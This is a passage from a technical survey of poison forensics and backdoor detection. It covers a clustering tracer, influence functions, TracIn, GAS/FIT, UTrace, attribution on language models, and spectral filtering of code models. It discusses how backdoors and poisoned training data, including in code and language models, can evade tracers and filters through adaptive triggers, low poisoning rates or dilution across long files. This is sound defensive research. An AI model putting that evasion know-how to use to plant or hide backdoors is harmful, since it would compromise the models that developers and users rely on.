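The tracer tests whole clusters because a single poisoned example seldom makes much difference. If an attacker has planted 5,000 images with a yellow square, a model trained on 4,999 of them will learn the square just as well, so each image would look harmless if tested alone, although together they cause the attack. When only a few BadNets images remain, even together they have almost no effect, as with the 57 that survived filtering in the worst run by Tran and colleagues. On average, each image removed in that run had added only about 0.4 percentage points to the attack's success rate, which random variation between training runs could easily hide.

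A brute-force search for the right group is infeasible because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. Clustering reduces the search to two candidates per round.

Influence functions estimate how much a model's output depends on each training example separately. When Shan and colleagues used them to trace BadNets on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were both below 69%. They suggest that the group effect explains these poor results. On ImageNet, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

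They also compared the tracer with two existing filters, applied after the attack. Spectral signatures needed no changes, but Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger from the model, needed an extra step to find training examples that activate the network in the same way as that trigger. The table gives precision, then recall, for the two filters. On the same five attacks, the tracer's precision was at least 99.1% and its recall at least 97.1%.

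| Attack | Spectral signatures | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% / 92.4% | 98.7% / 96.6% |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 96.0% / 93.7% | 91.1% / 97.2% |
| Trojan, VGGFace | 93.1% / 89.8% | 94.8% / 97.4% |
| Physical backdoor, Wenger Face | 43.2% / 67.4% | 0% / 0% |
| Malware backdoor, EMBER | 2.1% / 15.1% | 0% / 0% |

The filters did nearly as well as the tracer on simple digital triggers. Spectral signatures had a precision of 2.1% on the malware backdoor, where guessing would have given 1%. Neural Cleanse found no trigger in the last two attacks.

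Shan and colleagues tested Deep k-NN and L2-norm outliers, two methods that look for outliers among the representations, against the triggerless attacks. Precision ranged from 35% to 58% and recall from 43% to 80%, which they describe as similar to random guessing. The methods did much better than that, because random guessing at a poisoning rate of 0.01% would give a precision of 0.01%. Taken at face value, Deep k-NN's results on Bullseye Polytope and CIFAR-10 (36% precision, 74% recall) mean that it flagged only about ten images, few enough to check by hand, of which three or four were poisoned.

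The comparison leaves out SPECTRE, which was already available and usually found much more poison than spectral signatures did. Unlike the tracer, spectral signatures did not use the attack event, so it is unclear how much of the tracer's advantage comes from its map of the data and how much from using that event.

### A shared effect instead of an odd appearance

The tracer works only if the poisoned examples affect the model's parameters in a similar way, and differently enough from clean examples for k-means to keep them in one cluster. The poisoned examples can look normal to a person and need not be outliers in the dataset. An attacker cannot easily avoid this distinctive effect, since poison has to change the parameters to work.

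Some evidence for the distinction comes from TaCT, an attack whose trigger works only on certain images. Its designers found that poisoned and clean examples were inseparable in the network's representations. Shan and colleagues could still separate them, and TaCT reduced the tracer's precision and recall by less than 4%. They believe the map works better because it measures effects on the parameters instead of activations.

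This explanation may be incomplete. For a single linear layer, the map contains only the representation h and the output probabilities p, so two examples that agree in both have the same position on it. The advantage must then come from differences in the probabilities, or from the repeated pruning, which removes the clean data that concealed the poison. The paper does not separate these possibilities, for example by running the same pruning procedure on plain representations.

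More recent results on language models suggest that gradients do not always separate poisoned data from clean data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 instruction-and-answer pairs, 5% of them poisoned with a two-letter trigger and an answer whose sentiment had been altered. Several methods that compare gradients did badly at finding the poisoned pairs because they were so similar to the clean ones. A method that uses gradients of the representations found nearly all the poisoned pairs.

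Code files pose the same difficulty because a few poisoned tokens hardly affect the gradient of a long file, so a poisoned file may be clustered with clean files of the same kind. When Gao and colleagues tested the tracer on code completion models, it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack and the vulnerability.

### Attempts to evade the tracer

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew exactly how the tracer worked and could read all the training data. In most of these tests, evasion reduced the attack's success more than the tracer's accuracy. When attackers made their poisoned examples resemble clean ones on the tracer's map, the success rate of one backdoor fell from 99.5% to 28%, while precision stayed at 95.9% and recall at 96.7%. For Bullseye Polytope, success fell from 86% to 9%, with precision and recall still above 95%. Making the resemblance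 closer caused both attacks to fail completely.

Adding extra examples to confuse the clustering had a similar result. The Trojan attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%, and precision fell by 5.7 percentage points to 94.1%. However, the paper's overview puts the largest loss from any countermeasure at less than 4%.

Other attempts to evade the tracer barely weakened the attack but had little effect on tracing. When attackers tried to split the poison into two separate groups, the Trojan attack still succeeded at least 97% of the time, and the tracer's precision and recall stayed at about 97% or higher. When they combined two triggers in one input, precision and recall stayed above 98.4%. When attackers could poison up to half of the training data, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

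These tests used images and started from attacks that the tracer already handled well. An attacker whose poison naturally resembles clean data would not have to weaken the attack to hide it.

### Events with other causes

A wrong output may have a cause other than poisoned data. It can be an ordinary mistake, or the result of an evasion attack, in which an attacker alters the input after training. The tracer can often recognise these cases in its first round. Shan and colleagues reason that such errors depend on fine details of how the model fits its whole training set, so unlearning any large part of the data should disturb them. If unlearning each of the two clusters separately weakens the error, the tracer rules out neither and reports that the error was not caused by poisoning.

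For each dataset, the tests covered 100 events from each of four kinds of evasion attack and 100 ordinary errors. The tracer attributed none of these 2,500 events to poisoning. But a poisoned dataset would also fail the first round if k-means happened to split the poison, so a "not poisoned" verdict is less certain than it may appear.

The test cannot establish intent. If a careless contractor labelled a batch of stop signs as speed limit signs, those images would share an effect on the parameters, and the tracer could correctly flag them as responsible though the contractor meant no harm. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which proposes a procedure for investigating AI incidents, recommends keeping open the possibility that the model worked as trained and nobody attacked it. It treats the results of training-data attribution as indicators of the cause that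 need support from other evidence.

An attacker may also stage a false-flag event, producing an error that leads the tracer to an innocent data provider. Running the input through the stored model would expose an invented output, but not a real error that the attacker had searched for. Shan and colleagues expect such an attack to be difficult, because the attacker would need access to the training data and would have to meet an additional goal when constructing the input. They did not test it, and they recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action.

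### From a flagged example to its source

To learn who supplied the flagged examples, the investigator needs provenance data, a record of where each example came from and how it reached the training set. These records must be accurate and hard to falsify, or an attacker could attribute the poisoned examples to someone else. Shan and colleagues call the provenance of training data an open problem.

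Even good records may show only where the data was poisoned, not who did it. If the flagged examples came from many unrelated contributors but all passed through the same server, someone may have tampered with them there. The model's owner can then secure the server, just as they would stop buying from a vendor whose data had been poisoned.

Provenance also helps with false positives. The tracer wrongly flagged about 1,000 clean images on ImageNet, which would be a serious problem if each one led to an accusation. An investigator can instead compare the share of flagged examples from each source. A contributor with 490 flagged images out of 500 is much more suspect than a contributor with one. This works less well against an attacker who spreads the poison over many accounts.

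Attacks can be traced more directly to their source in federated learning, where many participants, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updates. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, present what they describe as the first poison-forensics method for this setting. It starts from a misclassified input and identifies the malicious clients. According to Gao and colleagues, such tracers typically assume that the operator stored gradient information during training.

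## Tracing an attack by estimating each example's influence

Shan and colleagues' tracer tests whole groups of training examples. An older approach scores each example separately for its contribution to the attack event and flags the highest scores. These scores usually start from the leave-one-out effect, which is how much the loss on the attack event would change if the model had trained without that example. The loss is computed with the bad output as the right answer, so removing a poisoned example should raise the loss.

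### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated the answer without retraining the model once per example. They borrowed the influence function from robust statistics, which describes how an estimate moves when one observation gets slightly more weight. Removing one of n examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the loss on the attack event is

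(1/n) × ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, a is the attack event, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the trained parameters. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average training loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the example pulls on the parameters, H⁻¹ converts that pull into a change in the parameters, and ∇L(a) converts that change into a change in the loss on the attack event. An example has more influence if it pulls the parameters in a direction where the loss on the rest of the data rises slowly.

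The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for the 350-million-parameter CodeGen it would take up about 490,000 terabytes at four bytes per number. Koh and Liang get a good approximation of H⁻¹∇L(a) without building the Hessian, by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessians of individual examples' losses. Each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. The investigator computes this approximation once per attack event and then needs only one gradient per training example.

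The predictions closely matched the changes that Koh and Liang measured by retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and parameters that minimise it. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

### A hundred copies of the same poison

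Even an exact answer to the leave-one-out question can mislead an investigator. Suppose a number b measures how strongly a model responds to a trigger, from 0 (no backdoor) to 1 (the full backdoor). Each of k identical poisoned examples adds ½(1 − b)² to the training loss, and a penalty of ½b² pulls b towards zero. The total is lowest at b = k/(k + 1).

With 100 poisoned examples, b is 0.9901, and removing any one of them lowers it by only 0.0001, to 0.9900. The 100 single-example scores add up to 0.01, but removing all the examples together lowers b by 0.99, which is 100 times as much.

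The influence function correctly predicts that removing one of the 100 poisoned examples lowers b by only about 0.0001. Each example's gradient is small because the model has already learned the backdoor from the other 99, and the Hessian is large because lowering b would raise the loss on those 99. If there were only one poisoned example, removing it would lower b from 0.5 to 0.

### Following the loss through training

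*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which instead credits each training example with the fall in the attack event's loss during the steps that used that example. If every step uses one example, the credits add up to the total fall in loss over the whole of training. With the 100 copies, the loss falls from 0.5 to almost zero and each copy gets about a hundredth of the credit, so their scores add up to roughly the effect of the group.

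Tracking the loss at every step would be impractical, and the attack event is unknown during training anyway. Pruthi and colleagues instead use checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers often save at intervals. The score is

Σ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(a, θₜ)

where the sum runs over the checkpoints, θₜ is the set of parameters saved at checkpoint t, and ηₜ is the learning rate (the step size). It is high if training on z repeatedly pushed the parameters in a direction that also lowered the loss on a. There is no Hessian to deal with, but the investigator needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint.

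To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and ranked all the images by how much each one influenced its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. Deliberate poison can be harder to find than labelling errors, because a model often learns it easily.

### Why poisoned examples can get low scores

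Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, demonstrated this with an artificially easy case. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. The networks then classified every new zero as an airplane. Without the added images, they would have put roughly half of such digits in each class, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four influence estimators tested, including influence functions and TracIn, consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential images, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

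As with SEVER, the cause was that examples the model already fits well have gradients close to zero. The cross-entropy gradient contains a factor of about 0.5 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 50%, and 0.001 at 99.9%. The networks learned the zeros so well that the losses on them were often several orders of magnitude below those on the photographs. Difficult photographs had large gradients, so they received high scores for almost any input, even one they had little to do with.

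Hammoudeh and Lowd correct this by dividing every gradient by its own length:

GAS(z, a) = Σ (ηₜ/B) × (∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(a, θₜ)) / (‖∇L(z, θₜ)‖ ‖∇L(a, θₜ)‖)

GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity, and B is the number of examples in a batch. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it depends only on their directions. Suppose the attack event's gradient has length 1. A well-learned poisoned example might have a gradient of length 0.01 and a cosine of 0.9, while a difficult clean example might have a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.05. Their raw scores are 0.009 and 0.5, so the clean example ranks far higher. After normalisation, the scores are 0.9 and 0.05. Each of the 100 copies gets the highest possible cosine, however small its gradient.

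With normalised gradients, the five highest-ranked images in the frog and airplane test were consistently zeros. A variant called GAS-L normalises each layer of the network separately, because layers with large gradients can hide a signal in the others. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's networks, two layers held only 0.04% of the parameters but contributed more than half of the gradient's length.

### Finding the attacked input before anyone reports it

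An ordinary prediction typically depends a little on many training examples. An attack has to change a prediction with a small number of examples, so each of them must have an unusually strong influence on the attacked input. Hammoudeh and Lowd use this difference to look for victims of an attack without waiting for a report. Their framework, FIT, works as follows:

1. For each input that the defender wants to check, compute the GAS score of every training example, using the model's own output as the label.
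2. Standardise the scores by subtracting their median and dividing by Q, a robust measure of spread based on the distances between pairs of scores.
3. Take the κ-th highest standardised score, where κ is a small number chosen in advance, and rank the inputs by it. Using the κ-th score means that one or two odd examples do not raise an alarm.
4. For the most suspicious input, remove the training examples whose scores exceed a cut-off, and retrain. Repeat until the model no longer gives that input the suspect label.

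Step 2 needs robust statistics because poisoned examples would inflate the ordinary standard deviation, making their own scores look less extreme. If a share ε of the scores sits at the same high value, that value can be at most √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. The limit is 8.2 for 150 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, and only 3 at ε = 10%. Using the median and Q removes this limit, because both withstand corruption of up to half of the data.

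Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on four published attacks. The speech attack used a burst of white noise to make a network misclassify spoken digits, and the image backdoor used altered pixels or added noise. The other two attacks had no trigger. One targeted a 125-million-parameter language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the other targeted an image classifier. The table gives the results of step 4 with plain GAS.

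| Attack | Poisoned examples in the training data | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text, no trigger | 0.07% (50) | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Images, no trigger | 0.2% (50) | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

The procedure keeps removing data until the attack on the chosen input fails, so its effect on other inputs with the same trigger is more informative. Across all such inputs, the speech backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%, or to 6.7% with GAS-L.

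The procedure identifies poisoned examples well but not perfectly. In the text attack, it removed 0.02% of the clean data, or about 13 reviews, so roughly one in five of the removed reviews was clean. The stopping rule also limits recall, because the attack can fail while much of the poison is still in the data. When Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted the triggerless image attack to evade GAS, the procedure defeated one version after removing only 17.5% of the poisoned images. That may be enough to repair the model, but it leaves most of the poisoned images unidentified.

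FIT was also good at picking out the attacked inputs, ranking them almost perfectly for the two backdoors and the text attack. For the triggerless image attack, which had a single target, it ranked that target first about three times out of four. But checking each input requires a score for every training example, so FIT is better suited to checking a shortlist than everything a model produces.

The method may miss an attack that uses fewer than κ examples. It may also miss one that makes up a large share of the data, such as 10%, because the poisoned examples are then too common to count as outliers. The clustering tracer handled BadNets at that rate, so the two methods may complement each other. GAS would also fail if the poison were no better aligned with the attack event than clean data. Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted an attack to try to achieve this, but it had little success. It lowered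 a standard measure of how well GAS ranked the poison above the clean data, where 1 is a perfect ranking, only from 0.73 to 0.68.

### Tracing an attack to a data owner

Hospitals or banks sometimes want to train a model together without showing one another their records. Secure multi-party computation allows this by splitting the data among several servers so that no single server can read it. This also stops anyone from inspecting the data for poison. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) adapted GAS to identify which participant supplied the poison without revealing the scores of individual records.

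During training, UTrace saves checkpoints and computes each example's gradient for the last layer or two of the network. It compresses these gradients into much shorter vectors with a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products between them. After a misclassification, it computes the GAS score of every example and averages the k highest scores for each data owner. Owners with unusually high averages become suspects.

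Averaging over all of an owner's examples would hide a small attack. If an owner holds 5,000 images, of which 5 are poisoned and score 0.9 each while the rest score about zero, the average over all 5,000 is 0.0009, but the average of the 32 highest scores is 0.14. Rose and colleagues found that averaging the k highest scores with k = 32 worked well for several attacks on CIFAR-10.

The researchers compared UTrace with a method that unlearns each owner's data in turn and checks whether the error disappears. One to four of the ten owners were malicious, and the researchers set the threshold for an accusation so that honest owners would rarely be accused. The table shows the share of malicious owners that each method identified.

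| Attack on CIFAR-10 | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one malicious owner | Unlearning, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| BadNets with noisy labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Subpopulation | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Against BadNets with one malicious owner, unlearning wrongly accused 2.5% of the honest owners, while UTrace accused 0.02%. Rose and colleagues designed the version with noisy labels to defeat unlearning. It makes the model's output on triggered images nearly uniform, which is also the output approximate unlearning is meant to produce, so unlearning the poison changes little. They conclude that UTrace did better in most cases, except against Sleeper Agent. But unlearning also did better on the subpopulation attack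 when only one owner was malicious.

Unlearning one owner's data at a time can miss owners who collude. If two owners each hold 50 of the 100 copies in the earlier example, removing one owner's data lowers b only from 0.990 to 0.980, so neither appears responsible. GAS instead compares gradients at saved parameters, where a copy's score does not depend on how many other copies exist.

Both methods did poorly on the two clean-label attacks, Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent. UTrace's ranking was still useful for Witches' Brew because a malicious owner always came first, but that owner's score was often too low to justify an accusation.

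Secrecy makes the computation slow. For CIFAR-10 on a fast local network, preparing the gradients took 374 hours, or 1,372 hours with protection against servers that break the protocol. The unlearning method took 696 hours, or 2,734 with that protection. Once the gradients were ready, UTrace could trace an attack event in under a minute, or in about three and a half minutes with the protection.

### Attribution on large language models

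In early 2025, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* still described the amount of computation as a barrier to attribution on larger models. This is now much less of a problem. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) computes gradients only for the last four blocks of a language model and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. The method processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics cards. With seven such layers per block, each example takes up about 7 kilobytes, so the 80,020 files of the jinja2 case would need about 0.6 gigabytes, compared with 112 terabytes for full gradients of CodeGen.

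Accuracy varies much more. Reddy and colleagues tested their scores on models that began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. Guessing would rank a randomly chosen insecure program above a randomly chosen secure one 50% of the time. The scores did so 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model.

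Even the better result would not be precise enough to find rare poison. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the insecure programs would also flag about 6% of the secure ones. In the jinja2 case, this would mean finding 10 of the 20 poisoned files along with some 4,750 clean ones. (The comparison is only rough, because the starting point here was harmful text and not an insecure completion.)

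Gradient-based methods did even worse in the backdoor test from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* described earlier, which covered three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. The established methods tested included influence functions and TracIn. Of the 250 examples each ranked highest, only 4% to 8% were poisoned, while random selection would give 5%. RepT, the paper's new method, reached at least 99.7% on all three models.

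RepT combines the representation of the prompt's last token with the gradient of the representation at the response's first token. It then ranks the training examples by the cosine between their combined vectors and the attack event's vector. All the poisoned prompts shared a trigger, which probably affected their representations, so the result may not hold for poisoning without a trigger.

The established methods may also have failed because they estimated influence on the wrong quantity. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that the loss on a whole response may not capture the behaviour under investigation. They tested this on a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each ranking of the training examples by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Ranking the examples by their influence on the loss scored 0.095, while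 a random order would be expected to score 0.105. Ranking them by their influence on the model's preference for the bad answer over an alternative raised the score to 0.296, which is still far from reliable.

Li and colleagues also found that two methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. On a small image task where exact calculation was possible, the rankings from a single gradient step and from the Hessian formula were nearly unrelated. An investigator therefore has to decide what to measure before choosing a method. For an insecure completion, it makes sense to measure the probability of the unsafe call, since most of the surrounding code is harmless.

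### What an investigator needs to have kept

The methods differ in how much of the training history they need.

| Method | Model parameters | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, RepT | Final | Training data |
| TracIn, tracing every step | At every step | Training data, learning rates and the examples in each batch |
| TracIn over checkpoints, GAS | Several checkpoints | Training data and learning rates |
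| UTrace | Several checkpoints | Compressed gradients, their projection matrices, learning rates and the owner of each example |

If the training data and checkpoints survive, an investigator can recompute the gradients, so nobody has to store them. UTrace stores gradients because data owners may have to delete their records after training. Lost checkpoints are harder to replace, because an investigator would have to repeat the training with the same data order and random settings to reproduce the original run. Ten checkpoints of the 350-million-parameter CodeGen take only about 14 gigabytes.

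The timing of the saved checkpoints also matters. Pruthi and colleagues found that late checkpoints are less informative, because the loss has levelled off and the gradients are small. Rose and colleagues add that nobody can know in advance when a model will learn the poison, so evenly spaced checkpoints may miss the most useful moment. The formulas also assume plain gradient descent with batches of a single example, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. An investigator should therefore know which optimiser the developer used.

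The company that trained a model is the only party likely to have all of this. A firm that fine-tunes an open model on its own servers has the fine-tuning data and can save checkpoints, but it usually lacks the original training data. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's interface has the fine-tuning examples but not the model's parameters. *Daunce* (2025) tested attribution under those conditions on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. For inputs that triggered a planted backdoor, the highest-ranked training examples consistently included poisoned ones, but the paper shows this for selected queries and gives no recall figure. CodeTracer, from Gao and colleagues, does not use gradients.

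## Spectral filtering applied to code models

A developer checking a fine-tuning set before releasing a code model has no attack to trace yet, but can still use spectral signatures, which needs only the suspect data and a model trained on it. Researchers have tried this method on code more often than most other filters. It has found many poisoned examples in tasks where the model names or summarises functions, but has done much worse on models that write code.

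### How code differs from labelled images

Spectral signatures was designed to examine one class at a time. In the CIFAR-10 attack with 250 poisoned images, those images made up 4.8% of the target class but only 0.5% of the whole dataset. A code completion corpus has no classes, so a defender who filters it all at once has to detect poison at its smaller share of the whole dataset. Poison adds variance of ε(1 − ε)D², where ε is the poisoned fraction and D is the distance between the clean and poisoned means. With the CIFAR-10 percentages and the same D, this variance would be about nine times smaller across the whole dataset than within the target class.

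At ε = 5%, poisoned examples double the variance along their own direction if they lie about 4.6 clean standard deviations from the clean mean. In the jinja2 case, with 20 poisoned files among 80,020, they would have to lie 63 standard deviations away to have the same effect.

File length is another difficulty. The filter needs one vector per file, but a language model computes a late-layer representation for every token, whereas an image classifier computes one per image. Suppose poison changes the activations at 20 tokens of a 2,000-token file, and the defender averages over all the tokens. The file's vector then moves only a hundredth as far as the activations at those 20 tokens, and the variance due to the poison shrinks ten-thousandfold. The actual dilution may be smaller, because the trigger can also change the activations at later tokens, though not at earlier ones in a left-to-right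 model such as CodeGen.

Clean code also varies in many ways, including its purpose, libraries, length and author's style. Any of these can produce a direction with more variance than the poison adds.

### Scoring along several directions

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020), dealt with this last problem by using the top k singular vectors instead of only the first. The score of an example x becomes

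s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v₁)² + … + ((R(x) − R̄) · vₖ)²

where R̄ is now the mean over the whole dataset and v₁ to vₖ are the k directions in which the data vary most. The poison now has to stand out in one of k directions, which need not be the first. As Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) recount in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, the method worked better on code with ten or more directions than with one, and later studies commonly used k = 10.

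Using more directions does not help if the clean data vary much more along some of them than the poison does along its own. In the earlier example with two directions, clean points had variance 100 along A and 1 along B, and the poisoned 5% sat 8 units from the clean mean along B. With k = 2, each poisoned point scores about 58 because of its distance along B. But about 45% of the clean points score higher, since they vary so much along A. SPECTRE's whitening corrects for this difference in spread, but the top-k score does not.

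In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) average the activations of the last hidden layer over all token positions. When a file is too long for the model to read at once, they split it into chunks, score each chunk and give the file its highest score. Ordinary code in other chunks then cannot dilute the score of a short poisoned passage. However, longer clean files are more likely to be flagged, because they have more chunks that could exceed the cut-off. If each clean chunk has a 1% chance of exceeding it, independently of the others, a clean file of 20 chunks has an 18% chance of being flagged.

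### Naming and summarising functions

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi studied models that predict a function's name from its body, including code2seq, a network that predates today's large language models. They used two kinds of trigger, neither of which changed what the function did. A fixed trigger was identical in every poisoned function, while a grammar trigger varied in wording but followed a common pattern. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that both attacks succeeded almost every time and that spectral signatures detected both kinds of trigger at high rates.

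Yang and colleagues (a different group from the designers of DeCE) tested whether this would hold for less conspicuous triggers, using an adaptive trigger that differs from one function to the next and blends in with the surrounding code. They used 300,000 Python functions as training examples and poisoned 5% of them. The victim models were three pre-trained code models, CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5, which learned to predict a function's name and to summarise it in one sentence. The filter used CodeBERT's representations and removed as many examples as the attacker had poisoned. The table shows its recall.

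| Task | Trigger | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Fixed | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Summarising | Grammar | 95.0% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| Summarising | Adaptive | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Naming | Fixed | 85.2% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Naming | Grammar | 41.1% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Naming | Adaptive | 29.3% | 24.7% | 35.5% |

(The printed formula for these figures describes precision. When the filter removes exactly as many examples as are poisoned, precision and recall are equal. When it removes 1.5 times as many, precision cannot exceed 67%, yet the paper reports values above 99%, so those must be recall.)

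With the top-k score, adding a second direction raised recall on the grammar trigger in the naming task from 41% to 91%. In the summarising task, extra directions made almost no difference. The filter caught less than 2% of the adaptive triggers there, while removing 5% of the data at random would have caught 5%. The filter was probably scoring examples along the wrong direction, as in some of the pixel attacks on CIFAR-10.

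Recall also depended on the poisoning rate. At 0.5%, the filter found none of the grammar triggers in either task. At 1%, it found 91% of them in the summarising task but only 12% in the naming task. Activation clustering was no better. In the summarising task, its smaller cluster contained at least a third of all functions, and at most 12% of that cluster was poisoned.

The filter's effect on the attacks is harder to judge from the paper, because Yang and colleagues also ran the filter on the test inputs and counted an attack as failed whenever the filter flagged the triggered input. Measured this way, the fixed trigger's success rate in the summarising task fell from 100% to about 8% for all three models. Yang and colleagues report elsewhere that the filter caught 91.3% of fixed triggers in this task. That would leave 8.7% of the triggered inputs unflagged, so a success rate of about 8%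 over all inputs suggests that nearly every unflagged trigger still worked. After filtering, the training data would still have contained about 1,300 poisoned functions, probably enough for the models to learn the backdoor. For the adaptive trigger, the success rate on CodeBERT fell only from 98.5% to 96.4%.

Every poisoned function in the summarising task had the same summary, so about 15,000 of the 300,000 training examples ended in an identical sentence. A defender could easily have found them by counting repeated summaries, without looking at the model. The experiments measure how well a filter detects poisoned examples from representations of the code, which matters more when the attacker varies the output.

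### How much the settings matter

Le and colleagues suspected that the default settings partly caused the filter's poor results. They planted fixed, grammar and adaptive triggers in a Python summarisation dataset at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. For each trigger and rate, they tried 28 versions of the filter, varying k (seven values from 1 to 50), the source of the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5) and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). The 252 combinations took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics cards.

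Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The next table gives the success rates after filtering and retraining. Unlike Yang and colleagues, the researchers calculated these rates using only the triggered test inputs that the filter let through, so a flagged input did not count as a failed attack.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Default settings (k = 10) | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|---|
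| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammar | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammar | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, both the default and the best settings reduced the success rate of all three attacks to zero. The paper concludes that the defaults were suboptimal in six of the nine cases, although in its table the best settings have a lower success rate in only five. The researchers picked the best settings after seeing which ones worked, which a defender could not do. Even so, none of the 28 versions stopped the grammar trigger at a poisoning rate of 10%.

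The filter did best against the smallest attacks. A likely reason is that it removed the same share of the data at every poisoning rate. At a 1% poisoning rate, removing 10% to 15% of the data means removing 10 to 15 examples for every poisoned one. At 10%, it means removing at most 1.5, so the filter has to be far more precise.

The 98% for the fixed trigger at a 5% poisoning rate is consistent with the interpretation that, in the earlier experiment, the backdoor survived and the filter only flagged most of the triggered inputs. The results for the adaptive trigger conflict. At the same poisoning rate, one paper reports that 96% of attacks on CodeBERT got past the defence, and the other reports that none did.

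Le and colleagues state that after they removed 15% of the data with the best settings, 99.67% of what remained was clean. This implies that they found about 94% of adaptive triggers, whereas Yang and colleagues found at most 21% in this task. Le and colleagues removed more data and searched over more settings, but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap, so it remains unsettled how detectable adaptive triggers are.

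The clearest pattern was that larger values of k worked better at a poisoning rate of 1%, where attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average with k of 3 or less and 11% of the time with k of 10 or more. This fits the variance formula, because a smaller share of poison adds less variance, so the poison's direction ranks lower by variance. At 5% and 10%, small values of k did slightly better, but the differences were within the margins of error.

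Neither model's representations were consistently better for filtering. CodeBERT's worked better against fixed and grammar triggers, and CodeT5's worked better against adaptive ones. Detection also varied with function length, in opposite directions for the two models. With CodeBERT at 5% poisoning, the adaptive examples that the filter missed averaged 164 tokens, compared with 126 for those it caught. With CodeT5, the missed examples were shorter, averaging 44 tokens compared with 59.

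### Choosing settings without knowing the poison

A real defender does not know the poisoning rate, so Le and colleagues suggest inferring it from test scores. The defender holds back some of the suspect data, tests the trained model on it and compares the score with the one published for that model. A much higher score suggests a high poisoning rate, which calls for a small k, while a similar score suggests a low rate and calls for a large k.

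One test of this used BLEU, which measures how closely a generated summary matches a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. CodeBERT scored 17.7 when trained on clean data. With 5% of the data poisoned, its score rose to between 21 and 22, and with 10% to about 26. At 1% it ranged from 17.4 to 19.5, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

These scores are close to those expected if the model reproduced the attacker's summary perfectly for every poisoned test function. If 10% of the functions scored 100 and the rest scored 17.7, the average would be 25.9. The signal therefore comes from one fixed output that replaces the whole summary. Predicting a few poisoned tokens correctly in a long completion file would hardly change the score. For code generation, the advice would usually mean assuming a low poisoning rate and using a large k.

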